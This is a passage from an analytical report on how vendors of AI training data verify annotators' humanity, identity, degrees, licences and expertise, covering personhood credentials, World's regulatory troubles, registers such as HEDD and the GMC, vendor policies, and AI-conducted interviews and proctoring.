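Adler and colleagues, whose main authors include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, make a general case for such systems across the internet. They define a personhood credential by two requirements: an issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can link the holder's activity across services, even if issuers and services collude. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

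1. AI systems are becoming hard to distinguish from people online, because they can write like people, appear on video and operate websites.
2. They are also becoming cheaper and more widely available, so one person can run many convincing false accounts.
3. Existing defences are inadequate. AI can solve the puzzles that are supposed to stop bots and can produce false selfies. Fees exclude poorer people, identity checks collect more than a service needs, and phone numbers are too easy to obtain in quantity.
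4. AI cannot pass as a person in the physical world or break the best cryptography.
5. A credential that requires some offline step to obtain, and cryptography to use, would therefore let services limit each person's accounts without learning names.

The fourth premise supports the conclusion that a human enrolled, but not that a human is using the account today. A person can enrol and then hand the account to an AI system, which never has to pass as a person. The offline step can also be indirect, for example when the applicant visited a passport office years ago. If the issuer then examines only a photograph of the passport, the forged images described in the previous section become a threat again.

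Issuers would also gain considerable power. They could refuse people credentials, favour some services over others, or secretly create false credentials for themselves. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, minimal data storage and a choice between several issuers. Having several issuers limits the power of each, but it also lets one person hold several credentials. Adler and colleagues accept this because a few false accounts do less harm on a social network than thousands. An annotation vendor may be less tolerant, because if it accepts credentials from four issuers, one worker could open four accounts and cast four of the five votes on a comparison. The vendor could accept only one issuer, but that issuer would then regain the power that having several was meant to limit.

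None of this stops people from selling or lending credentials either. Adler and colleagues reply that each credential still gives only a limited number of accounts per service, and that it should expire or require regular re-authentication. That makes a large operation expensive, since someone who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 cooperative people. These limits work less well when a single account is valuable. An impostor who hopes to earn an American doctor's rate could afford to pay well for one credential.

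The paper mainly considers theft and governments that withhold credentials from dissidents, and gives much less attention to coercion. A labour broker might force people to enrol and then keep their phones. Proofs from those phones would be valid, and the broker could probably also bring the owners to the camera when re-authentication is due. Victims who escape would need a way to cancel the old credential and get a new one. But as Adler and colleagues recognise, people can collect extra credentials if replacements are too easy to get.

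Despite these problems, the argument is strong for social media, where the danger is one operator running thousands of accounts. It is weaker for expert annotation, because vendors already collect names and even one person posing as a physician can do harm.

### Where regulators stand on World

Several regulators have objected to how World collects and stores iris data, which is a separate matter from whether the scheme counts people accurately.

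Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop scanning irises in March 2024, after complaints about inadequate information, data collected from minors and difficulty withdrawing consent. About 400,000 people in Spain had already been scanned, and each had received cryptocurrency worth about €80, according to El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026). A Spanish court upheld the order. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority, which is World's lead data protection regulator in the EU because the company chose Germany as its main European base, found that World had breached several articles of the EU's data protection law. The authority ordered the company to delete iris codes it had collected without adequate safeguards and to give people an effective right to erasure, according to El Periódico's *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena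 su actividad en España* (2026).

World returned to Spain on 12 February 2026 with a shop in Barcelona, but suspended the launch four days later after a new warning from Spain's data protection agency. The agency demanded that the company explain why it needs to process biometric data and show that doing so is proportionate. The agency issues this kind of preventive warning when planned processing could break the law, so it isn't a finding that the new version does.

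Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed in January 2026 that Tools for Humanity had deleted the biometric data it collected from Kenyans, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. The company had scanned irises without first assessing the effects on data protection. The commissioner also found that rewarding people with cryptocurrency for registering violated the requirement that they give their data voluntarily.

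In April 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* listed Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places with bans or enforcement action. The list combines very different situations. El País includes Germany and Portugal, along with Italy, Austria, Poland and the United Kingdom, among the countries where World had recently launched.

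After these decisions, a vendor that wanted to require an iris scan would have to explain why it needs one when it already holds its workers' names and bank details. The Kenyan reasoning about rewards could also count against the vendor, since a worker whose income depends on a scan is under more pressure than someone offered €80 in tokens. But neither regulator has ruled on annotation work, and their objections to iris scans don't automatically apply to credentials based on documents.

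### What a buyer of expert data would gain

There is no clear evidence that any data vendor or research panel uses a personhood credential to admit people. The closest example is an undated proposal from HUMAN Protocol, a crowdsourcing project, to have people verified by World label data. Its author admits putting it together quickly with a language model. World's business partners in April 2026 included Zoom, Tinder and Shopify, none of which is an annotation vendor.

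Of the five claims a buyer may want confirmed, a personhood credential supports only that the worker is human and that the worker is distinct from the others. It shows that a human enrolled, but software may be doing the tasks, and it shows distinctness only among people who used the same issuer. According to Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia*, World ID shows that someone is human and unique, but not who they are. A cardiologist and a teenager would therefore send equally valid proofs. The vendor would need other ways to establish the worker's name, whether they hold a medical licence, and who did the work.

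A vendor that needs legal names to pay people also loses much of the privacy benefit. A credential could be more useful to a developer that buys from several vendors. If every vendor's sign-up process used the developer's project name to produce the tag, a worker who joined through two vendors would produce the same tag twice. The developer could then discard the duplicate votes without either vendor disclosing its list of workers.

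## Verifying degrees, licences and work history

Neither a passport nor a personhood credential lists its holder's degrees, so a vendor that sells doctors' work has to check qualifications separately. It can rely on three grades of evidence:

- the applicant's own statement, such as a résumé, a LinkedIn profile or a photograph of a diploma
- a public register that the vendor searches itself
- confirmation from the issuer, such as a university that compares the applicant's details with its own records

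Applicants supply the photograph of a diploma, just as they supply the résumé, so the photograph is not independent evidence of a degree. Diplomas are also harder to check than passports, which software can compare with a known national design. Each university designs its own diplomas and changes them over the years, so a vendor's staff can rarely tell what a genuine one should look like.

Work history can be harder to confirm than a degree. A LinkedIn profile is the applicant's own statement, even if colleagues have endorsed it. A former employer can confirm a job, but the vendor should find the employer's phone number itself, because an applicant could supply a friend's. Many employers will confirm only a job title and dates, so the vendor may not learn what work the applicant actually did.

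### Confirming a degree with the university

In the United States, many colleges send their records to the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that answers enquiries on their behalf. Its DegreeVerify service returns the degree type, subject and graduation date when it finds a match. According to *Credential Verification*, a commercial guide to such services, DegreeVerify confirms 75% of requests instantly. The other 25% go to the institution for manual review, which typically takes one to three business days.

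The service doesn't cover every college, so a missing record is weak evidence that an applicant has lied. An older estimate in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Notes From The Field* put the service's coverage at about 74% of students at institutions that can receive federal student aid. If that still held, a vendor checking 1,000 genuine graduates from a cross-section of those institutions would have to contact colleges directly about roughly 260 of them.

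The British equivalent is Higher Education Degree Datacheck (HEDD), which began in 2009. Jisc, which runs it, reports more than 140 participating universities and over two million completed verifications. According to the University of Buckingham's *Hedd Verifications*, the enquirer enters details the applicant has provided, including name, date of birth, institution, graduation year and class of degree. The London School of Economics checks these details for its own graduates against an encrypted dataset in real time, according to its *Verifying awards using HEDD*.

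HEDD can also return a partial match. Imperial College London's *HEDD and My Documents* gives the example of an enquirer who submits the wrong graduation year. An honest applicant may have misremembered the year, so a vendor should ask about the discrepancy before rejecting them. Hedd's *Frequently asked questions* says the service supplies contact details for universities outside the scheme and tells enquirers who holds the records of closed institutions.

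### Recruiting through universities

Handshake started as a careers network for students, so it has relationships with universities that other vendors lack. According to its job advertisement *AI PhD Student Researcher* (2026), 1,600 educational institutions use Handshake. Schools create accounts for some students. Such an account is some evidence that the school knew the student, but it doesn't show that the student graduated or later earned a doctorate elsewhere.

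People can also join Handshake's annotation programme without a partner school. They create an account with their own email address, and Handshake verifies their phone number. All applicants upload a résumé and describe their expertise. Most roles require graduate-level knowledge, but Handshake tells universities that it sometimes considers people with demonstrated expertise and no formal degree. A buyer therefore can't infer from Handshake's university network that every annotator has a degree, or that a university has confirmed it.

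### Looking up a licence

Licences are easier to check than degrees because professional regulators usually publish their own records. The General Medical Council in the United Kingdom lets anyone search for a doctor by name or number, and state medical boards in the United States offer similar searches. The State Bar of California publishes each attorney's number, status and disciplinary history. These registers show whether a licence exists as reliably as a letter from the issuer would, because the issuer maintains them.

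A medical degree normally lasts for life, but a licence can expire or be suspended, so a vendor that wants a practising doctor should check that the licence is valid, and check again later.

The National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that American health professionals use for billing and other transactions, is weaker evidence than a licence. The federal agency that issues it warns that an NPI does not show that a provider is licensed. It does not show that an applicant is a doctor either, since nurses, pharmacists and therapists also have NPIs. A vendor that finds an applicant's NPI should therefore still check the state board's register.

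### A valid licence and the wrong doctor

Regulators publish these registers partly so that patients can check their doctors, but impostors can read them too. A valid licence number therefore doesn't prove that the applicant is the licence holder, however accurate the register is.

Suppose an applicant enters the licence number of Dr Ana Ruiz, a cardiologist born on 4 March 1984, as their own. If the vendor checks only the number, the impostor will pass the check.

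The vendor can next compare the name on the register with the name on the applicant's passport. This stops an impostor called Beth Cole who uses her own passport, but not one who shares the doctor's name, Ana Ruiz. If 400 adults in the country have that name, the other 399 can each present a genuine passport that matches their own face and the name on the doctor's licence.

A date of birth would eliminate nearly all of the 399 namesakes. If their birthdays are spread evenly over 40 years, there are about 14,610 dates, and the chance that any of them shares Dr Ruiz's is 2.7%. The vendor must take the date from the passport, since a namesake could type Dr Ruiz's date into a form. The vendor also needs a record to compare the date with. Public medical registers generally omit dates of birth, but the medical school or the regulator will have Dr Ruiz's in its private records. Being able to check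 the date of birth is often the main advantage of asking the issuer about a licence that the vendor can already see online.

Finally, the vendor compares the applicant's face with the passport portrait. This stops a thief who has Dr Ruiz's actual passport but doesn't look like her. The vendor has now linked the applicant's face to the passport, the passport to a name and date of birth, and those details to a medical qualification.

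A forger who puts Dr Ruiz's details and his own photograph on a counterfeit card passes all these comparisons unless the document check detects the forgery. Even a perfect search of the medical register wouldn't lower his chance of success, because the details he copied are true.

To reduce that chance, the vendor needs something the forger can't copy or control. It could compare the applicant with the regulator's photo of Dr Ruiz, if the regulator offers that service. It could also phone Dr Ruiz through her hospital's switchboard or send a code to her hospital email address. The contact details must come from the hospital or the regulator, not from the application.

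American medical boards can already get a more demanding check from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which verifies doctors' identities and training. According to FSMB's *Credentials Verification Process*, the doctor submits a notarised identification form with a copy of a passport or birth certificate, and a notarised affidavit that includes a photograph. The medical school then completes a form about the doctor's education and certifies the diploma. FSMB also asks for evidence of any name change, which matters for a doctor who qualified under a maiden name but has a passport in a married one.

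This procedure adds a witness to the applicant's identity and confirmation from the school, neither of which a vendor gets by only searching a register. Impersonation is still possible, since a notary can also accept a forged document.

Publications, like licence numbers, may belong to someone other than the applicant. A search of PubMed, the public index of biomedical papers, may show that an A. Ruiz has written about heart failure, but not whether the applicant is the same A. Ruiz.

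### False universities, forged transcripts and foreign degrees

A diploma mill sells degrees for little or no study. Cifas' *Focus On Degree Fraud* describes a Canadian animal welfare charity that hired a Director of Animal Health with a supposed master's degree in zoology from "Marylebone University". The charity's HR manager had never heard of the university and phoned HEDD in October 2018, after the director had been hired, and learned that it didn't exist.

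A vendor that calls the number printed on a bogus institution's diploma might well reach someone who confirms the degree, so it should first check that the institution is genuine. Hedd maintains a list for this purpose, which in August 2026 included 471 recognised UK institutions and 243 bogus ones.

Those figures don't show how many applicants use false degrees, because one bogus university may have a thousand customers and another none. HEDD's two million verifications don't provide a rate either without a count of how many failed and why, since a check can fail because of a spelling mistake, a wrong date or a changed name as well as a forged transcript. People applying to train AI models may also differ considerably from other job applicants, so these figures don't show how common false degrees are among them.

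Forged transcripts usually name a real university, so checking with that university exposes them. This check fails if the institution itself sells fake qualifications. In January 2023 the US Justice Department announced charges against 25 people over a scheme that it said had sold more than 7,600 fake nursing diplomas and transcripts from three Florida schools. Buyers used them to qualify for the national nursing exam, and some passed it and obtained licences. A school involved could have confirmed the false diploma, and a state register would have shown a genuine licence.

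Degrees from abroad take more work to verify because neither the Clearinghouse nor HEDD covers the whole world. Medicine has an unusually good alternative in EPIC, run by ECFMG, an American organisation that certifies doctors who trained in other countries. Doctors upload their diplomas, postgraduate qualifications and registration certificates, and ECFMG verifies them with the bodies that issued them. One service, Cureambit, requires doctors to have a medical licence that is current within 90 days of registration.

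A physicist or an accountant may have no equivalent service, so the vendor has to find the right office at a foreign university or pay an evaluation company to do it. If the university no longer has the records, World Education Services (WES), which evaluates foreign qualifications, can issue only a simpler report based on an official letter from the university (WES, *My institution is unable to provide a complete academic transcript*). The letter gives the applicant's biographical data, degree, subject and year of award, and confirms that the university no longer has the records. It still comes from the university, but it can't help a buyer who needs to know which courses the applicant took.

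A confirmed foreign qualification must also match what the vendor tells buyers. The vendor shouldn't describe a doctor licensed only in India as a US-licensed physician. A buyer might prefer her for a rubric on Indian clinical practice but not for one on American prescribing rules.

### Digitally signed credentials

A university could give graduates a digital record that anyone can check without calling the registrar. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, has a common format for such records, called Verifiable Credentials, and published version 2.0 in May 2025. The university signs the record with a secret key, and the graduate stores it, often on a phone. A vendor uses the university's public key to check the signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the degree or date. The university can also publish a way to check whether it has revoked the credential.

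The standard doesn't establish which issuers deserve trust. A diploma mill can sign its records too, so the vendor still needs a reliable list of genuine universities and their keys.

Some signed credentials allow selective disclosure, where the graduate reveals only part of the record. One method works like this:

1. Dr Ruiz's medical school lists separate facts, such as her name, date of birth, degree, graduation year and grades. It adds a different long random number to each fact and scrambles the result in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse.
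2. The school signs the list of scrambled values and sends it to her with the original facts and random numbers.
3. Dr Ruiz sends a vendor the signed list, but only the degree and year in readable form, along with their random numbers.
4. The vendor scrambles those two facts again, confirms that the results appear on the list, and checks the school's signature.

The random numbers stop the vendor from scrambling all 14,610 likely dates of birth to see which one matches. However, two vendors that receive the same signed list can tell that they are dealing with the same graduate. More advanced signature schemes avoid this by producing a fresh proof for each vendor.

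Selective disclosure can make it harder to bind a credential to its holder. If Dr Ruiz reveals her degree but hides her name and date of birth, the vendor can't compare the credential with her passport. The school can instead tie the credential to a secret key on her phone, and the phone must then use that key to answer a new challenge each time she presents the credential. This stops someone who has only copied the credential, but not someone who borrows her unlocked phone. If the vendor already holds her passport details, it may be simpler for her to reveal her name and date of birth too.

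Adoption by universities is hard to measure because many digital diplomas don't use the W3C format. MIT began offering graduates tamper-evident digital diplomas in 2017. Imperial College London lets students share electronic certificates and transcripts with employers through its own portal, which it introduced to combat fraudulent documents, but it doesn't describe them as W3C credentials. None of the data vendors discussed below describes accepting signed degrees, so most buyers can't yet rely on them.

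### What Mercor's background check covers

Mercor describes its background check in two different ways. Its guide *ID Verification* calls the check "a separate process covering employment and education history". A buyer who read only that guide would reasonably expect someone to contact universities and former employers.

Mercor's *Background Check* doesn't describe such a process. The subtitle mentions "credential" verification, but the policy sets out these checks, which vary by location and field:

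- criminal records
- sanctions lists and professional disciplinary databases, for roles in finance and law
- civil litigation, for patterns such as fraud or malpractice
- watchlists for terrorism, money laundering and similar risks
- adverse media, meaning unfavourable news coverage

Two screening companies, Certn and Zinc, carry out the process. The policy details criminal certificates from individual countries and the documents, delays and costs workers may face, but it gives no procedure for confirming a degree, a licence or a former job.

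Mercor's onboarding guide lists four verification steps: the background check, the identity check, work authorisation and a phone number. It lists no separate step for degrees or licences, and no page title in Mercor's May 2026 index of help pages mentions verifying them. Mozibox, a job site, carried what appears to be a Mercor advertisement for clinical experts. The advertisement required relevant degrees and professional certificates, such as a nursing licence or an MD, but the application consisted of a résumé, an AI interview and a form, and took 20 to 30 minutes.

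Mercor may still check credentials. Certn or Zinc may confirm education for some projects, or Mercor's staff may search medical registers without telling applicants. But the documents show that passing a background check is not enough to establish a qualification. A buyer should ask Mercor which degrees and licences it confirmed, with whom, and how it matched each record to the worker.

The checks that Mercor does describe are useful for other purposes, but they can give false assurance of expertise. A search of a disciplinary database may reveal that a real lawyer lost her licence, but it will find nothing on someone who never became a lawyer and is searched under his own name. Likewise, a search for malpractice suits will probably find nothing on someone who has never treated a patient.

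Checks can also go out of date. Mercor reuses a cleared background check for five years on projects that need the same type of check. A buyer relying only on that check might not know that a doctor had lost their licence four years ago.

### What other vendors publish

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies and AI work, makes the most specific claims. Its *Introducing Domain Experts* (August 2025) described healthcare professionals submitting licence documents and completing clinical assessments. *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare* (Denison, 2026) describes a stronger process for the company's pool of over 20,000 healthcare professionals. In this process, Prolific first runs identity and quality checks, then looks for each person in the GMC register, the NPI system or their own country's equivalent. It also checks specialties.

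Prolific's *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation* adds that the register checks happen in real time, but Prolific doesn't explain how it connects a register entry to the person who passed the identity checks. It may compare names and dates of birth, or only names. For other fields, Prolific's *Domain Experts* lists skills tests, qualifications, work experience and publication records, but doesn't specify which of these Prolific confirms with an issuer.

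OfficeHours, which supplies American physicians for AI training, says in *Expert Data Services* that it verifies them independently through NPI registration and PubMed publications. Anyone can search both sources, including an impostor.

Outlier's published requirements are less demanding. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, applicants provide identification, a current résumé and a LinkedIn profile with their education and work experience. Outlier reviews the résumé against the minimum requirements for a field and gives applicants skill screenings. The FAQ doesn't describe contacting universities or licensing bodies.

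Handshake AI's *Identity verification and account authenticity* reserves the company's right to verify "relevant qualifications or credentials" and prohibits false ones. The policy doesn't commit Handshake AI to checking every worker or specify how it would check.

| Vendor | Evidence of qualifications that it describes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Résumé and LinkedIn profile | Applicant's statement |
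| Handshake AI | Résumé, with possible credential checks | Applicant's statement, and possibly more |
| Mercor | Résumé, with education checks mentioned but not explained | Unclear |
| OfficeHours | NPI and PubMed | Public records |
| Prolific, for clinicians | Medical registers or NPI | Public records |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and actual practice may be better or worse. None of the five publishes a routine procedure for confirming degrees with universities. Outlier and Prolific also test applicants' skills, but a skills test can't confirm that someone holds a licence.

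### Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme

Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme, which supplied training data for Google's chatbot, then called Bard, allegedly didn't check its experts' degrees. Sam Blum's June 2025 report for Inc., one of the few accounts of this kind, drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore summarises Blum's findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

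Scale was supposed to staff the programme with authorities in relevant fields. According to the documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what Scale called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning. A former manager on Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, said that clients required certain degrees but that "there were no verification checks". The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) repeats a quote from the same report, in which a former contributor said Scale had "no authentication at the beginning".

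Scale tried other controls. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Some contributors Scale had removed used a VPN to return. Excluding a country also shuts out its real experts and doesn't stop unqualified people who live elsewhere.

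Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies. He said the documents showed that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The published evidence doesn't establish how much bad data, if any, reached Google, or whether it affected the chatbot.

The allegation about degrees is based mainly on former workers' recollections, while the documents are the stronger evidence for the spam. Osborne's published reply addresses the spam but not whether Scale confirmed the required degrees. A filter that removed all the gibberish could still have let through a fluent, plausible answer from someone without the qualification the client had requested.

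## Video interviews as a test of identity and knowledge

A medical register can confirm that a doctor holds a licence, but it doesn't show how much she knows about a particular subject. Other fields that vendors recruit for, such as poetry or physics, have no licence to look up. Vendors therefore also interview applicants, usually on camera with an AI system asking the questions. The interview tests knowledge, and the recording may also help verify identity because it shows the face of whoever gave the answers, though an interview can do one of these well and the other badly.

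### How Mercor and micro1 interview applicants

Mercor's *AI Interview*, a guide for applicants, describes a conversation of about 20 minutes, in English unless Mercor specifies otherwise. An AI interviewer asks questions about the role, produces a transcript and evaluates the answers. Some interviews cover the applicant's past work in depth, and others test language or reasoning. According to an anonymous review in Glassdoor's *Mercor Coding Analyst Interview Questions*, the AI bases its questions on the résumé, so an applicant who lists a programming tool may have to explain how it works. Such questions make bluffing harder, although applicants can influence them by choosing what to list.

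Applicants to Mercor must keep their full face visible during the video interview, and the company stores the video, audio and transcript. Mercor may also require applicants to share their whole screen. According to Mint, the company told the Wall Street Journal that this applies to a small percentage of applicants, but its guide doesn't explain which ones. Mercor's glossary lists "domain knowledge and communication skills" as what the interview assesses, but doesn't give a scale or the weight of each.

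More is known about scoring at micro1, a recruitment platform that also supplies annotators to AI developers. Its interviewer, Zara, spends about seven minutes on each skill and 20 to 40 minutes in total, according to micro1's *Meet Zara*. Applicants for annotation roles also do a "human data exercise", according to micro1's *How the AI interview works*. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, a study with two authors from micro1, describe the process:

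1. The platform turns the employer's job description into a list of skills and a plan for the interview.
2. Zara asks an opening question about each skill, then follow-up questions that depend on the answers.
3. A language model reads the transcript and any coding work, and rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior.
4. The recruiter receives these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a proctoring score meant to detect cheating, and a link to the video and transcript.

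Mercor's claimed acceptance rate of 1% to 2% is hard to interpret without knowing who counts as an applicant. In one of the micro1 experiments, the platform invited 25,536 applicants for a junior engineering job to an interview. About 6,400 completed it, and 287 met the platform's threshold, which required a proctoring score of at least 70%, two years of experience and adequate skills. That is 1.1% of those invited but 4.5% of those who completed the interview, because most of those invited never finished it.

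### How well interviews predict good work

Researchers measure an interview's validity by the correlation between interview scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They usually have performance data only for the people an employer hired. If the employer hired only high scorers, their scores vary little and the correlation looks weaker than it would across all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much.

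The table shows the revised averages, which *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares with the older ones. The last column converts each revised average into the chance that the higher scorer of two applicants would also be the better worker, assuming that scores and performance follow a joint bell curve.

| Method | Older estimate | Revised estimate | Higher scorer is the better worker |
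|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

A structured interview asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers against a fixed guide. It had the highest average validity in the review, but 64% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Its validity also varied widely between settings and would be below 0.18 in about one in ten. These estimates come mainly from conventional hiring. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues did not yet have comparable evidence on recorded video interviews.

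In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested whether an AI can conduct a job interview as well as a person. A recruitment firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and the researchers randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned to a human or an AI without a choice, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment.

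Job offers went to 8.70% of applicants with a human interviewer and 9.73% of those with an AI interviewer. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Much of this difference came from the extra offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the revised version of the paper, adds that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study, but the firm had no role in the analysis.

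The experiment is good evidence that an AI can ask useful questions, but much weaker evidence that AI interviews work for choosing specialists. Human recruiters scored the interviews, whereas Mercor and micro1 also use AI for scoring. The recruiters gave interview scores less weight, and the language test more, when an AI had conducted the interview. Speaking clearly is also a large part of a customer service job, while many annotators mainly write. Accepting an offer and staying for a month don't show that someone is a real specialist, since an impostor posing as a cardiologist could easily do both.

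The micro1 experiments are closer because an AI scored the interviews. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview. When recruiters saw the AI's reports, 46% of the finalists they chose passed a final human interview, compared with 29% when recruiters saw only résumés and an automated résumé score. The hiring managers didn't know which recruiters had chosen each finalist. There were only 140 finalists, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. micro1 advertises a fivefold improvement in this pass rate, but in both experiments it rose by a factor of about 1.6.

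The AI also found exaggeration that a résumé alone would not have revealed. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An outside developer checked 60 interviews and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's decisions about whether an applicant had shown any proficiency. In all seven disagreements, the AI had credited a skill of which the developer saw no evidence. This check covered only whether the AI could tell some knowledge from none, which is much easier than telling a competent cardiologist from an excellent one.

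Interviews may add less for established specialists. In micro1's historical data, when a model compared a junior candidate who passed the final interview with one who failed, it ranked the passing candidate higher 62% of the time without interview ratings and 79% of the time with them. For other candidates, the figure rose from 78% to 86%, and Aka and colleagues expect smaller gains in senior and specialised roles. They didn't measure performance after hiring, so their results show that one interview predicts another, but not whether either predicts good work.

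Neither Mercor nor micro1 appears to have published data linking interview scores to annotation quality. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, argues that better vetting leads to better placements, and reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the scores were. A vendor could test whether scores predict quality by admitting a random sample of low scorers and having reviewers grade everyone's work without seeing the scores. If it admits only high scorers, its data will have the restricted range of scores that Sackett and colleagues had to correct for.

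A vendor can also test candidates on tasks closer to the job. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, describes choosing annotators through four tests and doesn't mention an interview. In one test, candidates graded or ranked AI answers in 31 questions and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. This shows whether an annotator can apply the developer's standards, but it would show whether a doctor's medical judgement is sound only if qualified doctors had written the reference grades. Mercor's paid work trials and micro1's human data exercise could serve a similar purpose, but neither company explains in its guides how it scores them.

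### Whether the right person answered

A video interview can show that the person on camera has the required knowledge, but the vendor has to compare that person's face with the one verified in the identity check to know who they are. Suppose Beth Cole, who has no medical training, opens an account in her own name and a cardiologist takes the interview for her. Beth can then pass the identity check with her own passport. Unless the vendor compares the two faces, her account will have the cardiologist's score even though both checks worked.

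Mercor treats the interview and the identity check as separate steps. An applicant quoted in Glassdoor's *Mercor Interview* (2025) did the interview first and uploaded identification afterwards. Mercor has the recording and selfie needed to compare the faces, but its public guides don't describe such a comparison. At micro1, recruiters typically don't open the link to the video, so a buyer can't assume that anyone there has looked at the applicant's face either.

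Software could make the comparison, but the vendor would have to keep the recordings, which creates a privacy risk. A breach in 2026 exposed recorded Mercor interviews, according to Bianet.

Different kinds of deception call for different defences:

| What happens | Is the account holder on camera? | Is the knowledge their own? | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-in takes the interview | No | No | Comparing the face with the identity check |
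| The applicant gets live help from AI | Yes | No | Proctoring, or a supervised test |
| Altered video shows someone else's face | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Liveness checks and tests for manipulated video |

Face matching doesn't detect live AI assistance, because the right person is on camera. Mercor forbids applicants to compose their answers with a language model, but the rule alone doesn't show how many applicants follow it. micro1 uses time limits, video data, a record of browser tab switches and an AI classifier to look for cheating.

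Vendors' figures don't show how common any of these deceptions is among annotators. micro1 claims that its proctoring model, Ava, catches 93% of cheaters, but its research page gives no method or false alarm rate for that figure. The company trained the latest version on 30,000 human judgements of how likely someone was to have cheated. If it also tested the model on judgements like these, the 93% measures agreement with people's suspicions rather than with confirmed cases.

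Even if the figure is accurate, a buyer needs the false alarm rate to interpret it. Suppose 100 of 2,000 applicants cheat, and the model flags 93 of them and 5% of the honest applicants. That 5% is 95 people, so slightly more than half of the applicants it flags are honest. The 1,812 applicants it doesn't flag include seven who cheated.

A vendor's own detections don't show how many applicants cheat, because they leave out everyone the vendor missed. An anonymous survey of applicants would help, although some people would not admit to cheating. An experiment in which known stand-ins apply would measure how many the vendor catches, but not how many apply in ordinary hiring. A buyer who is offered a figure should ask which of these methods produced it, and whether the people studied were applying for annotation work.

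Reusing interview results also makes it less certain that the person interviewed is the person now doing the work. Mercor keeps a completed result for other applications that need the same interview. At micro1, an applicant who has certified every required skill since July 2025 can skip the interview. Reuse saves honest specialists time, and the vendor could still check identity by comparing a new selfie with the old recording.

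### Accent, fluency and unexplained refusals

Bianet reports that AI interviewers, including Zara, count filler words, measure speaking speed, and use applicants' cadence and enunciation to judge how logically they think. This would disadvantage a physicist who knows her subject well but speaks slowly in English. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns more generally that an interview can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

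According to Aka and colleagues, micro1's skill ratings come from a language model that rates the transcript and coding work, and a transcript doesn't record an accent. An accent could still affect the rating if the software transcribed an answer incorrectly. Transcribing "hypertension" as "hypotension", for example, would turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. The platform also rates soft skills, and its scoring prompts are secret, so outsiders can't rule out a penalty for less fluent speakers.

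Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that an AI can judge reasoning from a voice. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four leading voice systems on tasks where both the words and the delivery mattered. According to the abstract in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, the systems acted on the words, approving bank transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices and enrolling callers whose agreement was clearly sarcastic. The paper didn't test Mercor's or micro1's interviewers, but its results suggest that critics and vendors may both overestimate how much such systems detect in a voice.

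Mercor's AI interviewer may interrupt after a long silence, and Mercor advises applicants to keep their answers short and avoid long pauses. This puts some speakers at a disadvantage, because someone translating a technical explanation in their head may need those pauses, although they can tell the interviewer that they haven't finished. micro1 offers interviews in more than ten languages, which helps to separate knowledge from fluency in English, at least when the project doesn't require English.

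Written tests wouldn't necessarily be fairer than interviews. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues compiled, the average score gap between white and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations for structured interviews, 0.54 for job knowledge tests and 0.67 for work samples. In the Philippine experiment, 3.3% of surveyed applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by a human. Neither finding measures the effect of an accent.

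Some applicants complain that they can't tell why they failed. Bianet cites PhD holders and experienced AI workers on Reddit who see "no rhyme or reason" in who gets hired. Such posts don't show how often vendors reject good applicants, since people who were hired have less reason to complain. A company that accepts 1% to 2% of applicants may also reject many qualified people because it has too few places.

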